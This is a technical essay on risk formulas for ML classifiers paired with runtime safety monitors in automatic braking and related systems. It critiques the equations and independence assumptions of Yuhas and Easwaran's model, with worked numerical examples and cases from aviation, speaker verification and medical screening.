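A is the presence of a hazard, B is the classifier outputting 0, and C is the monitor not flagging the image. The last factor, 1 − c, is the probability that the monitor does not flag an image given that the classifier has missed a hazard in it. If the monitor tends to fail on the same images as the classifier, c is low, so the formula already accounts for this. An analyst needs to assume independence only when replacing c or d with another figure, such as the share of all images that the monitor flags. The drawback of the exact form is that c must be estimated from images on which the classifier missed a hazard, and only five in 10,000 images are of this kind.

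### Checking the formula at its extremes

A formula for two components should give the right answer when one of them does nothing. *t-DCF* (2018) applies this check to a related formula for speaker verification, in which a second detector screens recordings for fake speech. A dummy detector that lets every recording through should leave the verification system's score unchanged, and it does when the test contains no fake speech. This check and two others also work for the braking formula.

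| Monitor | c | d | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0.5099 |
| Running example | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2295 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Flags every miss and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |

A monitor that never flags leaves the classifier's risk unchanged, and one that flags everything makes the risk equal to that of always braking. Even an ideal monitor leaves a risk of 0.0099, because it can only add braking and so can't cancel the classifier's false alarms.

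Speaker verification also shows how the formula handles more than one kind of hazard. The system should accept the genuine user and reject both other people and fakes of the user's voice. It accepts a speaker only if both detectors do, so rejection corresponds to braking. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) lists the nine combinations of three kinds of speaker and three possible decisions. Five are correct and four are errors. Two of the errors are rejections of the genuine user, one by each detector, and correspond to unneeded actions. The other two, accepting another person and accepting a fake, correspond to missed hazards. The risk is again a sum over the errors, where each term multiplies how common that kind of speaker is, how severe the error is and how often it happens.

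The two-event formula therefore extends to several hazards by splitting its first term into one term per hazard, each with its own frequency, severity and pair of error rates. For a braking system, the hazards could be pedestrians and stationary vehicles. The speaker verification formula, however, needs the two detectors' decisions to be independent, because its error rates are calculated on that assumption, as *An initial investigation on optimizing tandem speaker verification and countermeasure systems* (2020) notes. Using error rates conditional on the other detector's decision would make the assumption unnecessary.

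### When a monitor raises the risk

Subtracting the risk without the monitor from the risk with it leaves two terms:

change in risk = S1 × (1 − h) × (1 − a) × d − S0 × h × m × c

The first is the risk added by the extra unneeded actions (0.0196 in the example), and the second is the risk removed by the monitor catching misses (0.3). Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a similar division for monitors in general. They measure a monitor's safety benefit (safety gain), the danger that remains when it is in use (residual hazard) and its harm to the system's normal performance (availability cost). In the braking example, the residual hazard corresponds to the 0.2 from misses that the monitor doesn't catch.

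The monitor lowers the risk only if the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens when

S0 / S1 > (1 − h) × (1 − a) × d / (h × m × c)

The right-hand side is the number of unneeded actions that the monitor causes for each missed hazard it prevents. In the example it is 0.019602 / 0.0003, or about 65. The monitor is therefore worth having only if a missed hazard is more than about 65 times as bad as an unneeded action. Severities of 1,000 and 1 easily meet this condition. With severities of 3 and 1, which Yuhas and Easwaran used in their experiment, the same monitor would raise the risk from 0.011 to 0.030. Their simulated town had extra vehicles and pedestrians, so hazards were presumably much more common than in the example, which would make the break-even ratio lower.

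Dario and colleagues measured a very different case. When they ran all three types of monitor together on their runway detector, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the images that caused errors. They also needlessly rejected about 30% of all images, an availability cost of about 0.3. The detector was wrong on about 20% of images, so the monitors caught errors on about 10% of all images, with three needless rejections for each error caught, compared with 65 in the braking example. The runway monitors are much less selective, but errors were so common on that test set that even a crude monitor could find many of them.

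The break-even ratio also depends heavily on where the car is driven. If hazards become ten times rarer and all the other rates stay the same, the ratio rises from about 65 to about 660. Once fewer than about one image in 1,500 contains a hazard, the ratio exceeds 1,000, and the monitor raises the risk even with the severities of the running example. A monitor that lowers the risk in a town centre could therefore raise it on an empty motorway. A designer could make the monitor less sensitive on motorways, but this would lower its catch rate there.

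It can help to rearrange the condition so that the monitor's two rates are on one side:

c / d > (S1 / S0) × (1 − h) × (1 − a) / (h × m)

For the running example, the right-hand side is 1.96, so the monitor has to flag misses about twice as often as it flags correct 0s. It flags them 30 times as often. A monitor that flagged both equally often would only add random braking, which would raise the risk in this example at any flag rate.

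The catch rate depends on both the classifier and the monitor, so a change to the classifier can turn a useful monitor into a harmful one. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, raise the possibility that further training of a neural network makes its error checker less effective. Suppose that retraining the braking classifier removes three of its five misses, the same three that the monitor used to catch. The classifier's miss rate falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but the monitor's catch rate falls to zero. The risk is still 0.2295 with the monitor, but would now be 0.2099 without it. The designer should therefore remove or retrain the monitor, even though it has not changed.

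An analyst who counts only missed hazards can't detect any of this. The fault tree of Gleirscher and colleagues has a single top event, in which the system reports no obstacle when there is one, and their target is less than one such failure per ten million hours. This is a reasonable way to show that a train meets a safety limit, but it doesn't help a designer decide how sensitive a channel should be, because every extra report of an obstacle, even a false one, can only improve the result.

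### The fault tree of Yuhas and Easwaran

Yuhas and Easwaran reach their version of the formula through fault tree analysis. An engineer starts with a system failure and works backwards to find the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Their classifier and their out-of-distribution detector each have five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Ea | Eα |
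| True positive | Eb | Eβ |
| False negative | Ec | Eγ |
| True negative | Ed | Eδ |
| Missed deadline | Ee | Eε |

Exactly one outcome in each column happens for every image. A late detector, like a late classifier, triggers no braking.

"True" and "false" mean different things in the two columns because the detector's task is to recognize unfamiliar images, not hazards. A flag on a familiar image is therefore a false positive for the detector. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that such a flag still prevents a failure if the classifier was wrong about the image. The braking decision depends only on whether there was a flag, so Yuhas and Easwaran group Eα with Eβ (a flag), and Eγ with Eδ and Eε (no flag).

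Their equations for the baseline system, which has no detector, are numbered (3) and (4) in the paper:

(3) P(E0) = P(Ec) + P(Ee)

(4) P(E1) = P(Ea)

E0 is a missed hazard and E1 is an unneeded action. For the system with a detector, they first describe the failures as combinations of events, where Epos means that a hazard is present:

(5) E0 = (Eγ or Eδ or Eε) and (Ec or (Ee and Epos))

(6) E1 = ((Eα or Eβ) and not Epos) or Ea

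The system misses a hazard when the detector raises no flag and the classifier either misses the hazard or runs out of time. It brakes unnecessarily when the detector flags an image that contains no hazard or the classifier raises a false alarm.

If neither component is ever late, (5) and (6) describe the same failures as the six-row table. P(Ec) is the joint probability h × m, and P(Ea) is (1 − h) × a. The probabilities differ only because Yuhas and Easwaran assume in equation (7) that, once the classifier has finished in time, the detector's result does not depend on whether the classifier was right. This makes c and d equal. In the running example, a detector that flagged 2% of both misses and correct 0s would raise the risk from 0.5099 to 0.5195.

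### Missed deadlines in the baseline

Equation (3) conflicts with the paper's own definition of E0, which requires a hazard to be present. The term P(Ee) includes every missed deadline, even on an empty road, where failing to brake is the right result. Equation (5) includes only the missed deadlines that coincide with a hazard. The corrected baseline would be

P(E0) = P(Ec) + P(Ee and Epos)

The dummy test from *t-DCF* shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier in the running example is late on 1% of images, whether or not they contain a hazard, and has its usual error rates on the rest. In 10,000 images, it is late on 100, only one of which contains a hazard. Adding a monitor that never raises a flag should not change the risk.

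| | Missed hazards in 10,000 images | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline by equation (3) | 104.95 | 10.50 |
| Baseline, corrected | 5.95 | 0.60 |
| With a monitor that never flags, by (5) and (6) | 5.95 | 0.60 |

A monitor that does nothing appears to reduce the risk by 94% under the published equations. The effect is large because hazards are rare and S0 is 1,000. It would be smaller in the simulated town, where hazards are more common and the severity is 3.

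Yuhas and Easwaran report a minimum risk of 0.6337 for the baseline and 0.2104 for the system with a detector, both with a deadline of 250 milliseconds. If they calculated the baseline's risk with equation (3), the result is too high by three times the share of images that had no hazard and for which the classifier missed the deadline. This error would account for the whole difference of 0.4233 if such images made up about 14% of the total.

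A smaller share might be enough, because the error also affects which baseline looks best. Larger images take longer to process, and Yuhas and Easwaran found that missed deadlines made the baseline worse at large sizes. They chose images of 192 by 192 pixels for it. If harmless delays on empty roads had not counted as missed hazards, a larger size might have had a lower risk. A fair comparison would therefore require correcting the old baseline's risk and searching again for the best baseline.

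### The conditional terms

From (5) and (6), Yuhas and Easwaran derive formulas for the two probabilities. Writing F for a flag and N for no flag shortens them to

(8) P(E0) = P(Ec) × [P(N) − P(N | Ee)] + P(Epos) × P(Ee | Epos) × P(N | Ee)

(9) P(E1) = P(Ea) + P(F) × [1 − P(Epos)] − P(Ea) × [P(F) − P(F | Ee)]

The last part of (8) covers hazards that the classifier was too late to detect. The first part should be the probability that the classifier misses a hazard and the detector raises no flag. By the assumption in (7), that is P(Ec) × P(N | not Ee), where the second factor is the chance of no flag when the classifier finishes in time. Ordinary probability rules give

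P(N | not Ee) = [P(N) − P(N and Ee)] / [1 − P(Ee)]

The bracket in (8) lacks the division and subtracts a conditional probability where the derivation requires a joint one. If the vertical bar means "given", as it does in the rest of the equation, the result can't be right. Suppose the detector stays silent on 98% of images, whether or not the classifier is late. The bracket is then 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, so the risk excludes the classifier's misses, however many there are. If the detector is silent more often when the classifier is late, which is plausible when the two compete for one processor, the bracket is negative.

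With the classifier from the deadline example and this detector, a correct calculation gives 5.83 missed hazards in 10,000 images, while (8) gives 0.98. Any error from (8) is an underestimate. The bracket equals the probability that the classifier is on time, multiplied by the difference between the chance of no flag when it is on time and the chance of no flag when it is late. This product can't exceed the correct value, which is the chance of no flag when the classifier is on time.

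Reading the bar in the bracket as "and", as Yuhas and Easwaran probably intended, removes most of the error. The result for the example becomes 5.78, which is less than 1% too low. The remaining error comes from the missing division.

The same slip in (9) has little effect. Its last term prevents an image from being counted twice when the classifier raises a false alarm and the detector also flags it. With "given", the term is zero in the example, so the count of unneeded actions rises from 294 to 296.

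Taken literally, (3) makes the baseline look too dangerous and (8) makes the system with a detector look too safe, so both errors favour the detector. The paper gives the total risks as numbers but shows the probabilities of the two failures only as colour plots, so a reader can't work out which form of (8) produced the results. Yuhas and Easwaran report that unneeded actions accounted for most of the risk that remained with the detector. That could be because the detector prevented most missed hazards, or because the calculation left many of them out.

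Anyone with the outputs of both components can measure the failure rates directly, without the equations. For each test image, they can check whether a hazard was present and whether the car would have braked, then count the two kinds of failure and divide each count by the number of images. This method accounts for late results and overlapping errors, and needs no assumption about independence between the components. Yuhas and Easwaran have published the code that generates their data and runs their tests, so others could repeat the comparison this way.

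## The assumptions behind the formula

Yuhas and Easwaran list eight assumptions under which their risk model holds. In plain words, they are:

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | A correct decision carries no risk worth counting. |
| A2 | The system always answers 0 or 1 and cannot decline to decide. |
| A3 | If either component outputs 1, the system acts to avoid the hazard. |
| A4 | Results on one image have no bearing on results on the next. |
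| A5 | The system stops any component that runs out of time and discards its unfinished work. |
| A6 | Stopping a component in this way triggers no action. |
| A7 | Whether the monitor finishes in time does not depend on what it would have found. |
| A8 | When both components finish in time, their results are independent of each other. |

A8, which makes the catch rate c equal to the false flag rate d, raises enough questions to need separate treatment.

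### Correct decisions that do harm

The argument for A1 is that designers have already minimized the risk of correct decisions under "safety of the intended functionality", the branch of automotive safety that covers hazards from systems working as designed. However, Yuhas and Easwaran give an unnecessary action a severity of 1 because another vehicle may hit the braking car from behind, which can also happen when the car brakes for a real pedestrian.

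Crash records suggest that automatic braking can make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for cars with and without these systems. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but were hit from behind 20% more often. The records don't show how often the braking was justified. Cars that only warned the driver, or that braked automatically only at low speed, were hit from behind 12–13% less often, so these systems don't always increase such crashes.

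Carmakers expect stricter rules to cause more phantom braking. According to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), their trade association argued that meeting the US standard for automatic emergency braking "will induce new incremental rear-end collisions". The companies behind this prediction wanted a weaker standard. The regulator kept the requirement that cars avoid all contact in its tests, but has since moved to postpone the deadline, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

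To drop A1, an analyst can give a correct stop its own average severity, Sc. The car stops correctly for every hazard it doesn't miss, which adds the term Sc × h × [1 − m × (1 − c)]. Rearranging the sum gives

R = Sc × h + (S0 − Sc) × h × m × (1 − c) + S1 × (1 − h) × [a + (1 − a) × d]

The first term is the same for every design because it depends only on how common hazards are. In the second, preventing a miss saves S0 − Sc instead of S0, since the car still has to make a hard stop. If a correct stop has a severity of 1, the risk in the running example rises only from 0.2295 to 0.2393, and the ranking of designs will rarely change.

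The correction matters much more with the published experiment's severities of 3 and 1. With the correction, preventing a miss would reduce severity by 2 instead of 3, which could change the best confidence thresholds. The total risk could change even more, because correct stops would add almost 0.5 to a reported risk of 0.2104 if half the images in the simulated town contained a vehicle or pedestrian and the car stopped for nearly all of them.

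### When the action is not safe

Yuhas and Easwaran justify A2 by pointing out that a system must still do something after it detects an unfamiliar image, even if it only continues operating while another model checks the image. They adopt A3 because earlier researchers used out-of-distribution detectors in the same way. Together, the two assumptions require an action that is safe to take whenever there is doubt.

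American Airlines Flight 903, whose main displays went blank during a stall, had a monitor without such an action. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), from the US accident investigator NTSB, describes the incident. The Airbus A300 was at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, when it stalled, rolled to extreme angles in both directions and dropped more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

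The computers that draw these displays reset and test themselves if the roll angle, pitch angle or airspeed changes faster than a set limit. The captain estimated that the displays were blank for two to three seconds, during which the pilots had only standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

The reset exists because pilots who trust a false reading can lose control of an aircraft, but taking the reading away can also make them lose control. Blanking the displays amounts to rejecting the data, so A2 fails, and it was dangerous in a stall, so A3 fails too. Littlewood and Rushby note that monitors of this kind turn a malfunction into a loss of function, and that some larger system then has to compensate. A formula for such a monitor needs a third term, the probability of a rejection times the average severity of what follows. That severity depends on who or what takes over.

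A3 can also fail for a car, because braking doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites tests in which cars approached a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided it in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024, so 44% of the newer vehicles still hit it at least once. These results don't separate the effects of late detection from those of late or weak braking.

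The formula with Sc also covers this case. If one correct stop in 20 comes too late and is as bad as a miss, Sc is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the risk in the running example rises from 0.23 to 0.72. About two-thirds of that risk comes from hazards the system detected, and a better monitor would do little to reduce that part.

In other systems, a flag may lead to no action. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two fuel control computers was calculating the right pump commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the flight warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The share of its monitor's flags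 that a system acts on, g, was zero on that flight. If g is the same for justified and needless flags, the formula needs g × c in place of c and g × d in place of d.

Designers can sometimes make A3 true by restricting what the system does before the monitor raises a flag. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) consider a delivery drone that lands when its monitor detects a problem with its vision. Landing immediately could bring it down in trees or on a road, so their controller adjusts the normal flight to ensure that the drone can always reach a safe area without relying on its vision network. This makes the route less direct on every flight, including the many on which the monitor never raises a flag.

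### Successive images

Yuhas and Easwaran concede that A4 is not strictly true, because what the camera sees depends on what the car did a moment earlier. They adopt it because their networks have no memory, so the result for one image doesn't enter the calculation for the next. But a network without memory will usually produce nearly the same output for nearly the same image. If it fails to recognize an oddly shaped van, it will probably fail again a quarter of a second later. Yuhas and Easwaran accept in their discussion of limitations that the assumption is "not feasible" for a practical system.

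The average risk per decision doesn't depend on A4, since the expected number of failures is the same whether they come singly or in runs. A4 matters for estimating how often the car will hit a pedestrian, because that depends on whether failures come in runs.

Suppose each pedestrian is in view for five images, and the car avoids a collision if it detects the pedestrian in any of them. The classifier has no monitor and misses 5% of hazards. It makes 14,400 decisions an hour and 1% of images contain a hazard, so the car meets 28.8 pedestrians an hour.

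| | Misses are independent | All five images are missed or none |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of missing a pedestrian in all five | 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrians missed per hour | 0.000009 | 1.44 |
| Average time between them | 111,000 hours | 42 minutes |

The miss rate per image is 0.05 in both columns. Real systems lie somewhere between the two, and the per-image rate alone can't show where. An analyst who wants to know the risk of driving should therefore count encounters instead of images:

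risk per hour = S0 × encounters per hour × P(miss lasts too long) + S1 × unneeded stops per hour

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated a probability of this kind for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their detector processes ten laser scans a second. A tracker keeps each detected object until the detector misses it in nine scans in a row. In the worst case, a crash then becomes unavoidable after about another half second without braking, or five more scans. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 scans.

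In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of scans. Salay and colleagues calculated that at most about one approach in 10,000 would contain 14 misses, assuming that misses are independent and allowing for sampling error. They add that independence suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector will probably keep missing if it misses them once. If the detector never recognized one stopped car in 1,000, at least one approach in 1,000 would contain a dangerous run of misses, ten times the calculated limit. Yet those cars would raise the miss rate per scan by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in a test.

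Recordings of real traffic contain very long runs of consecutive errors. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a case in which a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. Even if the detector missed half of all vehicles, the probability of 160 misses in a row would be less than 10⁻⁴⁸ if misses were independent. In another recording, a tracker reported a nonexistent object ahead for 19 seconds. Hard braking would not have been needed in any single frame, but a car that responded throughout would have slowed by about 26 km/h.

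The practical effect of a false alarm rate also depends on whether the alarms come in runs. At 30 images a second, a rate of 1% produces 1,080 false alarms in an hour of driving on an empty road, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. A designer might therefore make the car wait for three alarms in a row before stopping. If false alarms were independent, this would leave about one unneeded stop every nine hours (0.01³ × 108,000 = 0.108 an hour). If they came in runs of 30, because each phantom object lasted for a second, the car would make 36 unneeded stops an hour with or without this rule.

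Monitors have the same problem, because the conditions they detect tend to last. A false flag rate of 2% could come from scattered flags, or from a monitor that flags every image during the 2% of driving time when it rains heavily. In the second case, a car that brakes at every flag can't be driven in heavy rain. Lasting conditions also make the main network's errors persist. When rain began 20 seconds into a taxiing simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the network's estimates of the aircraft's position immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

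### Late results

A5 to A7 cover what happens when a component misses its deadline. Under A5, a common assumption in research on real-time systems, the system discards late work so that one slow image doesn't delay the next. This requires a processor that can abandon a job partway through. The small computer in the experiment by Yuhas and Easwaran runs the two networks one after the other, and each blocks the processor until it finishes. If a late job has to run to the end there, it takes time from the next image, so late results also come in runs. The formula can stay the same if engineers measure the rate of late results on a continuous stream of images.

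Discarding late work also turns some correct detections into misses, even though a detection that arrives 10 milliseconds late may still leave plenty of time to brake.

Under A6, the car does nothing when a result is late. Yuhas and Easwaran chose this rule, which is common in control engineering, to reduce false positives. The opposite rule would be to brake whenever the classifier is late. If the classifier is late on a share L1 of images with a hazard and L0 of images without one, the two rules give these probabilities for a classifier without a monitor:

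| When the classifier is late | P(missed hazard) | P(unneeded action) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | h × [L1 + (1 − L1) × m] | (1 − h) × (1 − L0) × a |
| Brake | h × (1 − L1) × m | (1 − h) × [L0 + (1 − L0) × a] |

The new rule removes L1 from the first failure and adds L0 to the second. The next table gives the results for 10,000 images in the earlier example, where the classifier is late on 1% of images whether or not they contain a hazard (L1 = L0 = 0.01).

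| When the classifier is late | Missed hazards | Unneeded actions | Risk with severities 1,000 and 1 | Risk with severities 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.95 | 98 | 0.605 | 0.012 |
| Brake | 4.95 | 197 | 0.515 | 0.021 |

Braking prevents one missed hazard and causes 99 unneeded actions, so it is the better rule only if a missed hazard is more than 99 times as bad as an unneeded action. A6 is therefore a design choice that depends on the severities, and designers can use the formula to compare both options.

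The choice also depends on which images are late. Yuhas and Easwaran note that their obstacle detector takes longer when it finds more boxes to sort through. Late images may therefore show busy streets more often than empty roads, which would make lateness a sign of a hazard. If half the late images contained a hazard, braking would cause one unneeded action for each missed hazard it prevented, so it would be the better rule for any severity ratio above 1.

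A7 rules out a dependence of this kind for the monitor. In the paper's list of assumptions, the monitor's lateness doesn't depend on its detection result, but in the text it doesn't depend on whether a hazard is present. These conditions differ because an image can be unfamiliar without containing a hazard. The justification for both is that the monitor's running time, by design, should not depend on what is in the image.

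The order in which the components run also matters, because if the obstacle detector went first, a busy scene could delay the monitor as well. In their timing tests, Yuhas and Easwaran always ran the monitor first. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of misses when it is on time. If it were late on 10% of images regardless of their content, its catch rate would fall to 54%, and missed hazards would add 0.23 to the risk. If it were late on half of the images in which the classifier missed a hazard, its catch rate would fall to 30%, and missed hazards would add 0.35. Engineers can avoid assuming A7 by measuring c and d with both components running against the deadline and counting a late monitor as one that raised no flag.

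### Assumptions missing from the list

The formula also requires the test images to represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge this implicit assumption and say that the calculated risk is invalid if the assumption fails, and that guaranteeing it may be impossible with real data. Their dataset has ten levels of rain, from none to 90%, with the same number of images at each. Eight of the levels are above the 10% limit they set for familiar images, so four-fifths of the dataset is out of distribution, a larger share than most cars encounter in use.

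Which design is better can depend on the mix of conditions. For example, a car might have a risk of 0.10 in dry weather and 0.60 in rain without a monitor, but 0.15 in dry weather and 0.20 in rain with one.

| Share of images with rain | Risk without monitor | Risk with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.1525 |

The monitor lowers the risk only if it rains in more than about 11% of images. The remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each condition and weight it by how common that condition is where the car will drive. The weights may also depend on the design. In the simulation, the camera recorded while a standard autopilot drove the car, but a car that stopped whenever it detected a vehicle would have recorded different street scenes.

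The hazard labels also have to match real hazards. Yuhas and Easwaran label an image as hazardous if it contains any vehicle or pedestrian, however far away. The US standard requires braking when a collision is "imminent", which NHTSA declined to define beyond the word's plain meaning. The standard also includes two tests for false activation. Suppose only five of the 100 hazard images in the running example show an imminent collision, and the classifier's outputs stay the same. Without a monitor, it would now miss 0.25 real hazards in 10,000 images instead of 5 and brake needlessly on 189 instead of 99. The risk would fall from 0.51 to 0.04 solely because the labels changed.

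Researchers who filter errors by relevance find that most are minor. Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error, and found that 65–93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds. *The missing link* counts only misses that could contribute to a crash, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a missed car as hazardous only if the car is in a marked region of the image. The right correction is to re-estimate h, m and a with labels for imminent collisions. Multiplying the old risk by the share of errors that matter would be wrong, because relabelling turns some correct detections into unneeded actions.

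Flight 903 shows how much a label can differ from the event it stands for. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked correctly when it detected a roll rate above its limit of 40 degrees a second. If testers had used the same limit to label their data, they would have found no misses and no false alarms, and the formula would have given a risk of zero.

The formula uses a single severity for each kind of failure, but unneeded braking can have very different results. In an investigation of two Honda models, NHTSA counted 475 reports of inadvertent automatic braking. Three of these involved crashes, and eight people were injured in total. Drivers are probably more likely to report an event that ends in a crash, so the true share of harmful events may be lower. The agency closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard,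 according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). An average severity taken from one manufacturer's cars may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Three tests of "any binary classification task"

Yuhas and Easwaran claim that their model covers any yes-or-no task. This is nearly true of the basic arithmetic. If a monitor can only turn a 0 into a 1, the probabilities of the two failures follow from h, m, a, c and d, whatever the 1 stands for. But whether the weighted sum is the system's risk depends on the task.

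Braking is the task the assumptions were written for, and it fits them best. Stopping is usually possible and usually safer than driving on, although it can be dangerous on a fast motorway or a railway crossing. The formula becomes a reasonable measure of risk if the analyst counts encounters instead of images, labels imminent collisions instead of visible objects, and includes stops that come too late.

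**Medical screening.** Suppose a classifier examines scans for a cancer, a monitor flags unusual scans, and a 1 from either leads to a follow-up test. Some assumptions fit this case better than they fit a car. Different patients' scans are roughly independent, unless a fault in the scanner affects a whole day's patients. Nobody needs an answer within 250 milliseconds, so A5 to A7 hardly matter. The clinic can choose whether A2 holds, since it could ask a radiologist to read the flagged scans instead of sending every patient for a test.

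A1 is the main problem. Treatment can harm patients, and some will die even if doctors find the cancer early. With the running example's rates, the monitor causes about 65 unneeded follow-up tests for each missed cancer it prevents. If a missed cancer has a severity of 1,000 and an unneeded test has a severity of 1, the monitor seems well worth having. But if the disease is almost as deadly when found early, a correct detection might have an average severity of 950. Preventing a miss would then reduce total severity by only 50, while the unneeded tests would add about 65, so the monitor would do more harm than good. The original formula can't show this because it gives every correct detection a severity of zero.

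**An aircraft alarm with no safe default.** Now suppose the hazard is faulty sensor data and the action is to blank the display. During a stall, a blank display may be as dangerous as a false one, so both severities could be 1,000. With the running example's rates, the monitor would then raise the risk from 10.4 to 29.7. Using the formula here leads to a sensible decision, which is to leave the monitor out.

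Both the severities and the rates change during a flight. In level flight, the roll rate almost never exceeds the limit, and a two-second blank would usually do little harm. In a violent stall, the roll rate can exceed the limit because the aircraft is out of control. Airbus told the NTSB that it knew of no earlier reset during such an upset, so an analyst who relied on past flights would have estimated the probability as zero. Level flight and upsets need separate risk calculations, each with its own rates and severities. They may also need different actions. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that the displays would not reset during an upset, whereas A3 requires the same response to every flag.

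## Whether the classifier and the monitor fail independently

Under assumption A8, the monitor's result does not depend on the classifier's result when both finish in time. Yuhas and Easwaran justify this by training the two components separately. Some out-of-distribution detectors read the classifier's internal layers, so any change to the classifier also affects the detector. The detector in their best design, however, is a separate network that learns to compress each image into 50 numbers. They picked the number that responded most strongly to rain, and the detector flags an image when that number is unusual.

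If the classifier and the monitor fail independently, engineers can test them separately. The catch rate c covers only images where the classifier misses a hazard, five in 10,000 in the running example. If flags and misses are independent among images with a hazard, c equals the share of those images that the monitor flags. An engineer could then measure c on 100 images instead of five, without running the classifier. The same shortcut gives d from images without a hazard.

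The shortcut fails if both networks tend to make errors on the same images. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of hazards in its own test, but only 20% of the hazards that the classifier misses. The risk is then 0.4295 instead of 0.2295, so the monitor reduces the risk by 16% instead of 55%.

Testing the classifier and the monitor separately can't rule out a higher risk, because it doesn't show how often both fail on the same hazard. The classifier misses 5% of hazards and the monitor leaves 40% unflagged. All the misses could fall within that 40%, or none could, so c, the share of misses left unflagged, could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk could then range from 0.0295 to 0.5295, and the upper figure is higher than the 0.5099 for a car without a monitor.

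### What equation (7) implies

Equation (7) is the formal version of A8. It uses the outcomes from the fault tree, Ea to Ed for the classifier and Eα to Eδ for the detector. For every pair of these outcomes,

P(Ex | Ey) = P(Ex | not Ee)

where x is a detector outcome, y is a classifier outcome and Ee is a late classifier. A matching line exchanges the two components. Each detector outcome therefore has the same probability whatever the classifier did, as long as the classifier was on time.

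This condition is much stronger than it seems, because each outcome includes the truth about the image as well as the component's answer. A miss and a correct 0 are the same answer, but a hazard is present only in the miss. If a flag is equally likely in both cases, flags depend neither on hazards nor on errors, and c equals d.

The detector's true positives and false negatives happen only on unfamiliar images. Under (7), these outcomes are as common when the classifier is right as when it is wrong. So if neither component is ever late, the classifier is wrong no more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But Yuhas and Easwaran counted images with more than 10% rain as unfamiliar because their obstacle detector began to get worse at that level. Equation (7) therefore contradicts both how they drew that boundary and the main reason for using an out-of-distribution detector.

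A weaker reading of A8 is that the results are independent once the true label is known. Among images with a hazard, the monitor flags misses at the same rate as correct detections, and among images without one, it flags correct 0s at the same rate as false alarms. This reading allows c and d to differ, and it could suit a monitor that looks for hazards itself, such as the second obstacle channel on the freight trains that Gleirscher and colleagues discuss.

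The weaker reading barely helps a rain detector. Pedestrians are not much more common in the rain, so the detector would flag images with and without a hazard about equally often, and c would again be close to d.

The table applies each assumption to the monitor in the running example, supposing that it flags 60% of all images with a hazard and 2% of all images without one. The monitor then flags 2.58% of all images.

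| | c | d | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | | 0.5099 |
| Independent given the true label | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2295 |
| Both networks struggle with the same images | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4295 |
| Independent as in equation (7) | 0.0258 | 0.0258 | 0.5223 |

Under (7), the monitor raises the risk by about 2%.

### A random alarm does as well as a good detector

When c and d are equal, a single flag rate q replaces both:

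R = S0 × h × m × (1 − q) + S1 × (1 − h) × [a + (1 − a) × q]

Only the monitor's flag rate affects the result, so an alarm that went off at random for a share q of images would have the same calculated risk as any detector with that flag rate. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, describes the standard plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, where the diagonal represents classifiers that answer at random or give every input the same answer. Plotting c against d in the same way puts every monitor that satisfies (7) on that diagonal.

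The risk is also a straight line in q. In the running example it is 0.5099 + 0.4801 × q, which rises from 0.5099, the risk of the classifier alone, to 0.99, the risk of a car that brakes at every image. A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so a designer who relied on (7) would set the flag rate to 0, which leaves the monitor out, or to 1, which makes the classifier pointless. Flagging everything is better only if a missed hazard is more than about 1,960 times as bad as an unneeded action.

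In the published experiment's dataset, 80% of images have more than 10% rain, so a perfect detector would flag 80% of test images if the test set had the same mix. Missed deadlines aside, equations (8) and (9) would give that detector the same risk as an alarm that flagged 80% of images at random.

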